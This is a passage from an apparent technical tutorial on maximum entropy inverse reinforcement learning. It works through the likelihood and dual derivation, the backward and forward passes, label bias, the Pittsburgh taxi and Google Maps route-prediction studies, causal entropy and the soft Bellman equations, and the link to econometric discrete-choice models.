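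$$-\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log P(\tau\mid\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta^\top\mu_E,$$

which is 0.90 whatever $Q$ is, because $\log P$ depends on the path only through its features. A forecaster who used the top row of the table instead would suffer an infinite loss the first time the driver took the ring road.

### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

Finding $\theta$ remains. Substituting the formula for $P$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\theta$ alone, known as the dual:

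$$g(\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta^\top\mu_E.$$

The right multipliers minimise it. Now suppose we ignore entropy altogether, assume that the driver follows $P(\tau\mid\theta)$ and look for the weights that make the $n$ recorded paths most probable. The average log-likelihood of those paths is

$$\ell(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log P(\tau_i\mid\theta) = \theta^\top\mu_E - \log Z(\theta) = -g(\theta).$$

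Minimising the dual is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood. The gradient is easy to find, because differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the model's own feature expectations:

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\, f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the observed features minus the expected features. If the model's routes take longer on average than the driver's, the gradient lowers the weight on minutes. A weight of zero makes the three routes equally likely, so the model's average is 28 minutes. The driver's average is 27, so the gradient is 27 − 28 = −1. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight to −0.1, which lowers the model's average to about 27.7 minutes. Further steps bring the weight to −0.417 and the average to 27, where the gradient is zero.

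Such a procedure can't get stuck at a false optimum. Differentiating once more gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell(\theta) = -\operatorname{Cov}_\theta[f(\tau)],$$

the negative of the covariance matrix of the features under the model. The variance of any weighted sum of features is at least zero, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards in any direction. It is concave, and any point where the gradient vanishes is a global maximum. Recorded trips with different origins and destinations each have their own $Z$, but a sum of concave functions is also concave, so one set of weights can still serve all of them.

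The argument requires the reward to be linear in $\theta$. It also allows more than one $\theta$ to fit best. If minutes and miles always rose together, the data could not separate their weights, and a line of weights would fit equally well. Every point on that line would give the same path distribution.

A driver who always takes the same route causes a different problem. If every recorded trip uses the motorway, the average travel time is 26 minutes, and the model can match it only by giving the motorway a probability of 1. No finite weight does that, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weight falls towards minus infinity. One remedy is to match the features only approximately. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing a tolerance in each feature is equivalent to subtracting a penalty on the absolute value of its weight. With a tolerance of half a minute,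 the weight for this driver is −0.76.

Some tolerance makes sense anyway, since $\mu_E$ is an average over a limited number of trips. Ziebart and colleagues give an error bound for these averages that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They contrast this with margin-based methods, whose bounds grow in proportion to the number of features.

### Computing the expected features

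Computing the gradient requires an average over all possible paths, and there are too many to list. A trip with 30 junctions and two exits at each has more than a billion possible paths. Arora and Doshi describe a related method that uses a distribution over deterministic policies instead of paths, but there can be $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies with $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states.

Ziebart and colleagues instead used dynamic programming, which reuses calculations across all the paths that pass through the same state. The version below is for trips that end at a known destination. A backward pass starts at the destination and calculates the total weight of the paths leading there from each state. A forward pass then uses those weights to predict where the driver goes.

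1. Backward pass. Set $Z(\text{destination}) = 1$ and $Z(s) = 0$ for every other state. Then repeatedly compute, for every other state and each action leading from $s$ to $s'$,

$$Z(s,a) = e^{r_\theta(s,a)}\, Z(s'), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a).$$

2. Action probabilities. Set $\pi(a\mid s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s)$.

3. Forward pass. Put probability 1 on the origin and push it through the network one step at a time, dividing it at each state according to $\pi$. Add up how often the driver is expected to take each action.

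4. Update. Multiply these expected counts by the features of each action to get the expected features. Subtract them from $\mu_E$ to get the gradient, change the weights and return to step 1.

After $n$ rounds of the backward pass, $Z(s)$ is the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all paths of at most $n$ steps from $s$ to the destination. Once the values converge, $Z(\text{origin})$ is the partition function. The action probabilities are correct because their product along a path is $e^{\text{reward}}/Z(\text{origin})$, the same probability the formula gives. Each $Z(s')$ in a numerator cancels the same $Z(s')$ in the next denominator.

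The update in step 4 can be an ordinary gradient step, but Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient instead of adding the gradient to it. They found it efficient and similar in effect to the penalty on absolute weights.

### The three-path example

Some earlier probabilistic models, including the one Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL, assign probabilities to actions one state at a time. An action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the reward of taking the action and then following the best path. Ziebart and colleagues used a small example to show how this differs from a distribution over whole paths.

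Three paths lead from A to B, and all have the same total reward because the reward is zero everywhere. Path 3 is separate from the start, while paths 1 and 2 share a road to a fork, where they split. The backward pass gives the fork $Z = 2$, since two paths lead from there to B. At A, path 3 contributes 1 and the road to the fork contributes 2, so $Z = 3$. A driver at A therefore takes path 3 with probability 1/3 and the road to the fork with probability 2/3. At the fork, the driver takes each branch with probability 1/2, so each of the three paths has probability 1/3 overall.

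The action-based model scores each action by only the best path that follows it. At A, the best path after either action is worth zero, so each action gets probability 1/2. The 1/2 that goes to the fork is then split again among the paths that leave it.

| Path | MaxEnt IRL | Action-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 50% |

On the return trip, all three roads split at B, so the action-based model gives each a probability of one third. Its predictions therefore depend on where the roads branch, even when the rewards are equal. Researchers call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences of words. It can make the highest-reward path less probable than a worse one. The action-based likelihood can also have several separate optima, unlike the MaxEnt likelihood for a linear reward.

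Whether equal shares are more realistic depends on what the driver sees as a separate choice. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, the driver may think of them as one route, and 25, 25 and 50 per cent would be the better prediction. MaxEnt IRL counts paths separately however slightly they differ. Economists who model route choice have long studied ways to correct for this overlap.

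### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues fitted MaxEnt IRL to GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the recordings to a map in which more than 300,000 road segments served as states, with 900,000 possible transitions between them. This gave about 13,000 trips, of which they discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

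The reward was a weighted sum of 22 counts, which were the miles of a route in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The weights were the same for every destination. To save time and limit loops, the researchers trained the model on a set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

For each test trip, each model received the origin and destination and predicted a route. The time-based model chose the fastest route. For the action-based model, the researchers tested both its most probable path and the path with the lowest cost under its learned weights.

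| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL came first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level but mostly small. Its predicted routes shared 3.5 percentage points more distance with the true ones than those of maximum margin planning, and only about 1 point more than the action-based model's lowest-cost paths. The gap in log probability was larger. If the logarithms are natural, MaxEnt IRL gave a typical route nearly three times as much probability as the action-based model did. It is unclear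 how well that gap reflects prediction of new trips, because the researchers measured it on the training set according to the paper's text, but on withheld paths according to the table's caption.

A much larger comparison found less difference between the two probabilistic models. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tested the same three approaches in nine metropolitan areas. With linear rewards, maximum margin planning predicted the driver's exact route on 42.4 per cent of car trips, while MaxEnt IRL and the action-based model each did so on 45.2 per cent. The action-based model gave the drivers' actual routes a higher probability on average, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. Both studies support using a probabilistic model over maximum margin planning, but the three-path argument is a stronger reason to normalise over whole paths than measured accuracy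 is.

A probabilistic model can also answer questions that a single best route cannot. Suppose a taxi has driven from A to B and its destination is unknown. Ziebart and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to get

$$P(\text{destination}\mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; \frac{Z(B \to \text{destination})}{Z(A \to \text{destination})}\,P(\text{destination}),$$

where $Z(B \to \text{destination})$ is the partition function for trips from B to that destination. A taxi heading west makes eastern destinations unlikely, because few good routes to the east start that way. The researchers tried this on trips to five places around the city, with a prior based on how often drivers went to each.

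### When the sums do not converge

Road networks contain loops, so there are infinitely many paths between most pairs of places, and the sum over paths may be infinite. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that this can happen even when every reward is negative.

For example, suppose a driver at a junction can leave for the office or first go round the block, either to the left or to the right, as often as they like. Let each lap have reward $r$. There are $2^n$ ways to drive $n$ laps, and those laps multiply a path's weight by $e^{nr}$, so the total weight is proportional to

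$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty (2e^r)^n.$$

This sum is finite only if $r$ is below $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$. At $r = -0.5$, the sum diverges even though each lap is penalised, because the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink. At $r = -1$, the sum converges, but under the model the driver still goes round the block 2.8 times on average before leaving.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* turned this into a general test. It uses a matrix with an entry of $e^{\text{reward}}$ for each possible step between two states other than the destination. The loss that MaxEnt IRL minimises is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. If we treat a lap as a single step, the matrix for the junction has one entry, $2e^r$. When the reward is linear, the weights that pass the test form a convex set, so all the weights on a straight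 line between two passing settings also pass.

As Ziebart and colleagues noted, if every recorded trip reaches its destination in finitely many steps, the weights that maximise entropy must give a finite sum. During training, however, a gradient step can overshoot to weights that give an infinite one. The Google researchers saw large spikes in the loss, mostly when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them by carefully choosing starting weights, learning rates and stopping conditions. A quick way to confirm that a set of weights is safe is to check that every row of the matrix sums to less than 1, because its largest eigenvalue is then also less than 1.

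They also sped up the backward pass. The usual version starts with a value only at the destination, so it needs at least as many rounds as there are steps from the farthest origin. Their version, MaxEnt++, starts each state with the weight of its single best path to the destination, which an ordinary route planner can find quickly. This made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

A more radical remedy, the researchers' Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, spreads probability over alternative paths for only the first $H$ steps and then assumes that the driver follows the best path. It cannot diverge for any finite $H$. With $H = 0$ it reduces to maximum margin planning (once the margin is included in the reward), with $H = 1$ to the action-based model, and with unlimited $H$ to MaxEnt IRL. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than MaxEnt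 IRL, though with the most flexible reward, exact matches rose only from 50.1 to 50.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options and rely on approximations further ahead.

### Paths of different lengths

Limiting the length of the paths also guarantees a finite sum. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that with this limit, the published algorithm does not compute the expected features exactly, and Ziebart confirmed this to them.

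One reason is that a limit on path length makes the right action probabilities depend on how many steps remain. If paths may have at most ten steps, a driver who has taken nine must reach the destination on the next one. The 2008 algorithm uses the same action probabilities at every step, so it gives some probability to paths that break the limit. The error is small if nearly all the probability lies on paths much shorter than the limit.

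Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm divides each path into the part before a given step, the step itself and the part after it. A forward pass adds up the weights of all beginnings of each length, and a backward pass does the same for all endings. Multiplying these two sums by the weight of the step itself and dividing by $Z$ gives the probability that the driver takes that step at that time. Since recorded paths have different lengths, the algorithm has to repeat the backward pass for each possible total length, and its running time grows with the square of the longest path's length.

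Padding all paths to the same length removes the repetition. The method adds a dummy state that a path can enter at any time without penalty but can never leave, then extends shorter paths with steps in that state. The fitted weights stay the same, but the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the longest path. Padding made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a 16-cell grid and about 100 times faster on a 64-cell grid.

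On the 16-cell grid, the exact algorithm also learned a much better reward. Planning with its learned reward instead of the true one reduced the value, summed over all states, by 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 version. But moves on this grid have random outcomes, which the 2008 algorithm handles only approximately, so the result does not show how large the error is on a road network.

Their test on taxi trips in Porto is closer to the original setting, with 292,604 road segments and deterministic moves. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than the 2008 algorithm, which did far worse than choosing the shortest route. That is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results, where MaxEnt IRL clearly did better than choosing the fastest route. One possible explanation is that Ziebart and colleagues trained on a limited set of reasonable paths, which kept most loops and detours out of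 the sum. The Google researchers rejected that restriction for their own system because a short list of candidates often omits the route a driver actually took.

Long paths also strain a computer's arithmetic. A path with a total reward of −800 has a weight of $e^{-800}$, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If this happens to every path from a state, the action probabilities there become zero divided by zero. Both Snoswell and colleagues and the Google researchers therefore store logarithms. With $V(s) = \log Z(s)$, the backward pass becomes

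$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp\big(r_\theta(s,a) + V(s')\big).$$

Subtracting the largest exponent before taking exponentials, and adding it back after taking the logarithm, keeps the sum within the range a computer can represent. The resulting equation is the Bellman equation for undiscounted, deterministic moves, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions.

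## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

MaxEnt IRL's path distribution assumes that the driver's choices determine the whole path. Random traffic jams violate this assumption, because the same choice can lead to a clear road or to a jam. A recorded path then reflects both the driver's choices and chance, and only the choices carry information about the driver's reward.

### The 2008 approximation

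In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled chance by imagining that every random outcome is settled in advance. Let $o$ be a list of where each action would lead from each state. Once we fix $o$, all moves are deterministic and the earlier formula applies to the paths that agree with it. Averaging over all possible lists gives

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) = \sum_{o\,:\,\tau \text{ agrees with } o} P(o)\,\frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta,o)}.$$

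There are usually far too many lists to sum over. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that $Z(\theta,o)$ is the same for every $o$. The sum then reduces to the probability that chance produces the outcomes along the path:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of an action is proportional to the total weight of the paths that begin with it.

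The approximation can favour the worse action. Suppose a person can choose a safe action with a reward of 2.5 or a gamble with a reward of 4 or 0, each equally likely. The gamble's average reward is 2, so the safe action is better. The approximation gives the safe action a weight of $e^{2.5} = 12.2$ and the gamble a weight of $0.5e^4 + 0.5e^0 = 27.8$. The model therefore predicts that the person will gamble about 70 per cent of the time.

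Nearly all of the gamble's weight, 27.3 out of 27.8, comes from the winning path. Under the formula, a person who gambles has a 98 per cent chance of winning, although the true chance is 50 per cent. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probability into the exponent. The winning path then scores $4 - \log 2 = 3.3$, which is higher than 2.5. It is as if the person could choose to win by giving up $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ of the reward.

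*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same error in methods that infer what an agent probably did, given that it acted optimally. Conditioning on a good result raises the probability of good luck as well as good decisions, so the resulting policy is risk-seeking.

The approximation is crude in this example, because $Z$ is 66.8 if the gamble would win and 13.2 if it would lose. But the exact average is also wrong, because it describes someone who sees the outcome before deciding. It gives the gamble a probability of 45 per cent, which is the average of 82 per cent when the gamble would win and 8 per cent when it would lose.

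Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 algorithm partly corrects this error. It takes the action probabilities from the approximate formula, but its forward pass uses the true dynamics to calculate where those actions lead. In the example, the simulated person gambles 70 per cent of the time and wins half of those gambles.

The fitted reward can still be badly wrong. Suppose a person gambles 38 per cent of the time and so earns 2.31 on average. For any weight on pay, the formula gives the gamble a probability of at least 49 per cent, and the model's average pay never exceeds about 2.25. The gradient is the person's average pay minus the model's, so it stays positive. Each step therefore raises the weight on pay, until the model predicts that the person will almost always gamble.

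### Measuring only the randomness of the choices

We could instead go back to the original principle and maximise the entropy of the path distribution under random dynamics. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) points out that the resulting distribution may not factor into a policy and the given dynamics, in which case no policy would produce it.

Considering only the distributions that some policy can produce solves that problem but leaves another. As Gleave and Toyer show, the entropy of a path (from a fixed starting state and without discounting) splits into two sums:

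$$H(\text{path}) = \sum_t H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t) + \sum_t H(A_t\mid S_t).$$

The first sum measures the randomness of the environment, and the second measures the randomness of the choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy". In the example, gambling gets a bonus of $\log 2$ for its coin flip, which is equivalent to raising its average reward from 2 to 2.69. The model would then give gambling a probability of 55 per cent.

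Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the second sum, which they called the causal entropy:

$$H(A\,\Vert\,S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has already happened, whereas ordinary conditional entropy, written $H(A\mid S)$, conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. If the safe option pays 2.5 and the gamble pays 4 or 0, the payout identifies the choice. The conditional entropy is therefore zero even for someone who chooses by tossing a coin, while the causal entropy is $\log 2$. Causal entropy comes from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback.

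### The soft Bellman equations

Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. With discounting, as in Gleave and Toyer's version, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E,$$

where the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The dynamics are given, so only the policy can vary. Attaching a multiplier to each feature gives the Lagrangian

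$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big] - \theta^\top\mu_E.$$

As in the deterministic case, the multipliers serve as reward weights. For a fixed $\theta$, the best policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, and we can find it by working backwards from the last step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing in the best way, counting the entropy of later choices. The policy in state $s$ has to maximise

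$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big(Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)\big).$$

With a multiplier $\eta$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives $Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s) - 1 + \eta = 0$. Each action's probability is therefore proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Putting this policy back into the sum gives its maximum, $V(s)$, and repeating the argument one step earlier gives the soft Bellman equations:

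$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The last line is the softmax policy. At the final step there is no next state, so $Q$ is just the reward. If the process never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the equations have a unique solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

The causal version averages over outcomes and then takes the exponential. The 2008 backward pass takes the exponential first and then averages, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes because the exponential function curves upwards. In the causal version, the gamble has a $Q$-value of 2 and the safe action has a $Q$-value of 2.5, so the gamble's probability is $e^2/(e^2 + e^{2.5})$, or 38 per cent.

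| Model | Effective value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 approximation | 3.33 | 70% |
| Path entropy, restricted to what a policy can produce | 2.69 | 55% |
| Exact average over outcomes settled in advance | 4 or 0, known before choosing | 45% |
| Causal entropy | 2 | 38% |

In the commute example, the driver's true weights are −1 per minute and −1 per euro, so the motorway is worth −29 on average and the town route −30. Maximum causal entropy gives the motorway a probability of 73 per cent, and the 2008 formula gives it 99.9 per cent. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 0.5, the motorway's average value falls to −38. The causal model then predicts that the driver will almost never take it, but the 2008 formula still gives it 99.8 per cent, because it values the motorway as a jam-free trip with only $\log 2$ subtracted, the equivalent of 42 seconds of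 extra travel.

When every action has a single possible outcome, the order of averaging and exponentiating makes no difference, and the two methods give the same result. The action-based model from the three-path example also gives the gamble 38 per cent, since it too compares expected rewards, but it still has label bias. The soft equations avoid both errors. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most contemporary approaches to IRL have converged on this framework.

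### Maximum likelihood again

Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax policy for some unknown $\theta$. The log-probability of a recorded path is a sum of $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the actions, plus terms for the starting state and the dynamics that don't involve $\theta$. Taking $\gamma = 1$ and substituting $\log\pi = Q - V$ turns the first part into

$$\sum_t\Big(\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s_t,a_t)V(s') - V(s_t)\Big).$$

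If the recorded outcomes occur as often as the dynamics predict, then on average the expected value of the next state cancels the $-V$ of the following step. From a fixed starting state $s_0$, only the first $V$ survives:

$$\ell(\theta) = \theta^\top\mu_E - V_\theta(s_0) = -g(\theta).$$

Here $g(\theta)$ is the dual function, the largest value the Lagrangian can take for a given $\theta$. Maximising the likelihood and minimising the dual are therefore the same problem, and the gradient is again the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's. With discounting, the result holds if the likelihood gives less weight to later actions. The fitting loop is the same as before, with the soft Bellman equations as its backward pass.

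Recordings are finite, so their outcomes rarely match the dynamics exactly. Suppose a person gambles 38 times in 100 and wins 25 of those gambles instead of the expected 19. The average pay is then 2.55, but no policy can earn more than 2.5 on average, so no weights match the recordings, and the gradient keeps raising the weight on pay. Maximizing the likelihood of the choices alone gives a sensible weight of 0.98, because the lucky wins don't affect that likelihood. Feature matching gives the same weight if we estimate how often the person takes each action and then use the known dynamics to calculate the average pay to match, which is 2.31. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that removing this noise makes better use of limited data.

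A wrong model of the dynamics causes a similar mismatch. Wei and colleagues show that the likelihood then contains an extra term, the difference between the next state's average value under the estimated dynamics and under the real ones. Dropping that term is safe only if the estimated dynamics are accurate in the states the demonstrator visits.

### When is the dual convex?

For any fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight-line function of $\theta$. The dual takes the highest of these lines at each $\theta$, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. This argument requires the reward to be linear in $\theta$ and the dynamics not to depend on $\theta$, but it holds however random the dynamics are. The 2008 paper claimed convexity only for deterministic moves.

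Ziebart and colleagues add two conditions to ensure that the dual's minimum also solves the original entropy problem. Some policy must achieve the demonstrated feature expectations, and the solution must give every action a positive probability. Matching the features only within a small tolerance handles cases that don't meet these conditions. When the recorded outcomes don't match the dynamics, the values of successive states no longer cancel, so the likelihood of the choices alone isn't always concave, even for a linear reward.

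Ziebart and colleagues say the original problem is itself convex, while Gleave and Toyer say that in general it isn't. Their accounts differ because they use different variables. Feature expectations are not linear in the policy, because the chance of reaching a state is a product of action probabilities from earlier steps. The expectations are linear in the variables used in the 2010 paper, which are the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, given what the agent has seen. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses a third set of variables, the long-run frequencies of each state and action. It studies large populations in which each member responds to the crowd as a whole, and for linear rewards it also obtains a convex dual.

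The causal version also keeps the guarantee on worst-case log loss. Ziebart and colleagues prove that it minimises this loss for a forecaster who must predict each action from what has already happened. The 2008 approach to random outcomes has no such guarantee.

One experiment tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The demonstrations were five flights of 100 steps by a controller designed for hovering, with noise added to its actions to imitate an imperfect pilot. The method fitted a cost function to these flights, and the best controller for that function was then computed. Judged by the true cost, this controller did at least as well as the noisy flights, while one based on maximum margin planning did poorly. The result shows the benefit of modelling imperfect behaviour, but it is little evidence about the treatment of random outcomes, because the comparison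 did not include the 2008 approximation.

### The same equations in econometrics

Economists had derived the soft Bellman equations more than twenty years earlier by a different route. According to Rawat and Rust, the economists also had to explain why people in the same recorded situation make different choices, which a model of optimal choice can't do.

In 1987, Rust solved this by assuming that each action $a$ has an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$, called a shock, that the decision-maker sees but the researcher doesn't. The shocks change from one decision to the next. For example, the driver might want to pass the bakery in town one morning and be in a hurry the next. The driver always picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, but the choice looks random to an observer who can't see the shocks.

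The model becomes tractable if the shocks are independent across actions and over time and follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, also called a Gumbel distribution. Leaving aside a constant that centres it on zero, a shock is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x/\sigma})$, where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the shocks. The best option is worth less than $x$ only if every option is, so we multiply:

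$$\prod_a\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))/\sigma}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-V(s))/\sigma}\big), \qquad V(s) = \sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

The value of the best option therefore has the same kind of distribution, shifted by $V(s)$. If the shocks have mean zero, $V(s)$ is the average value of the best option. The probability of choosing action $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, which economists call the multinomial logit formula. With $\sigma = 1$, these probabilities are the softmax policy, and $V(s)$ is the soft value function.

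The entropy bonus also has a counterpart, which is the average shock of the chosen action. When someone chooses action $a$, its shock averages $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so rarer choices come with larger shocks on average. In the example, the shock averages 0.97 when the person gambles and 0.47 when they play safe. Weighting these by how often each choice happens gives 0.66, which is exactly the entropy of the choice.

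Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic", and the fitting procedures are similar too. Like IRL, Rust's nested fixed point algorithm searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equations in an inner loop. In 1993, the econometricians Hotz and Miller avoided most of that work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. For a linear reward, those estimates let them calculate the long-run features of each action once at the start, without solving the decision problem again for each new set of weights.

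### Different meanings and different uses

Econometricians and IRL researchers disagree about where the randomness in choices comes from. In the econometric model, people choose optimally given everything they know, and the probabilities reflect the researcher's ignorance of the shocks. In IRL, the demonstrator randomises because the objective rewards entropy. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible justification, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information before a choice, but it covers only one-off decisions. Gleave and Toyer interpret the entropy term more simply, as a way for the model to treat departures from the best action as random mistakes.

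We can't tell from recorded choices whether shocks or mistakes explain the gambles, since both models give the same probabilities. But the answer affects what we conclude about a person's welfare. If shocks explain the choices, banning the gamble removes an option that was sometimes the best one, and the person's average value falls from 2.97 to 2.5. If the gambles were mistakes, the ban helps, because average pay rises from 2.31 to 2.5.

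The fields also use the reward for different purposes. Economists mostly use it to predict how people would respond to a change in policy and whether they would be better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated the preferences of car buyers in Denmark, where taxes on new cars are among the highest in the world. The fitted model predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. Such a forecast has to include the randomness in people's choices because it predicts what they will actually do. In IRL, the usual aim is to train a machine to perform the task, which it can do without reproducing that randomness. A forecaster using the fitted reward would predict that people gamble 38 per cent of the time, while a robot built to maximise the same reward would always choose the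 safe option.

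## Must the demonstrator be optimal?

An IRL method may assume that the recorded behaviour is optimal or close to it, and it may also have to compute the best policy for each candidate reward. A method can have either requirement without the other. Ng and Russell's first linear program assumes an optimal demonstrator but never computes a policy. MaxEnt IRL allows for imperfect paths, but it recomputes its policy after every change to the reward weights.

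| Method | What it assumes about the demonstrator | What it computes for each candidate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's first linear program | Optimal in every state | Nothing; one program finds the reward |
| Ng and Russell's path-based algorithm | The paths come from an optimal policy | An optimal policy |
| Feature matching | Good enough to be worth matching | An optimal policy |
| Maximum margin planning | Some reward puts the demonstration ahead of every other path | The best path on each map |
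| MaxEnt IRL | Departures from the best choice follow a softmax | A softmax policy |

### What each method does with mistakes

The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". A mistake in a single state can therefore rule out the true reward. For example, a driver may go through town out of habit, even though the true rewards are −30 for town and −29 for the motorway. The linear program rules out those rewards because it requires town to be worth at least as much as the motorway. According to The Gradient, the version that uses recorded paths still treats them as samples from an optimal policy.

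Maximum margin planning still needs a single reward under which the demonstration scores clearly higher than the alternatives. Ziebart and colleagues point out that no such reward may exist if the demonstrator is imperfect, or if the map omits something that mattered to the demonstrator, such as a school that blocks one street every morning.

For feature matching, Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise a linear reward. They guarantee that the learner does about as well as the expert, so if the expert does badly, the learner does too. If a driver goes through town by mistake, the matching policy goes through town just as often.

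MaxEnt IRL can improve on the demonstrator, because a planner can maximise the fitted reward without repeating the demonstrator's mistakes. But the softmax assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, and that only an action's value affects how often the demonstrator chooses it. Mistakes caused by a false belief don't fit these assumptions, though those caused by forgetfulness may.

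### When a mistake looks like a preference

Suppose the driver follows the softmax policy with the true weights of −1 per minute and −1 per euro, but believes that the chance of a jam is $p$ instead of 0.2. To this driver, the motorway is worth $-(20 + 30p) - 3$ and the town route −30. The log-odds of taking the motorway are the difference between these two values, $7 - 30p$.

Suppose an observer knows the true chance of a jam and that each minute lowers the reward by 1. The observer models the log-odds as $4 + 3\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ is the weight on a euro. Setting this equal to the demonstrator's actual log-odds gives $\theta_e = 1 - 10p$.

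| Driver's believed chance of a jam | Trips on the motorway | Inferred weight per euro |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 73% | −1 |
| 10% | 98% | 0 |
| 0% | 99.9% | +1 |

The fitted reward makes a driver who underestimates jams by half seem indifferent to tolls, and one who ignores jams seem to enjoy paying them. It matches the recorded choices perfectly in every row, so the error can't be detected from the fit. If the toll rises from 3 to 10 euros, the model for the middle row still predicts the motorway on 98 per cent of trips, while the driver takes it on 5 per cent.

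More recordings would not help. Villin and colleagues prove more generally that when a demonstrator is not quite softmax-optimal, the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations there are. The exception is a demonstrator who is more or less random than the model assumes. That difference only rescales the reward, provided the method allows rewards of the necessary size.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a short-sighted simulated person on a small grid who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A softmax model with a normal horizon would produce this path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so using the model to infer what the person wants gives the wrong answer.

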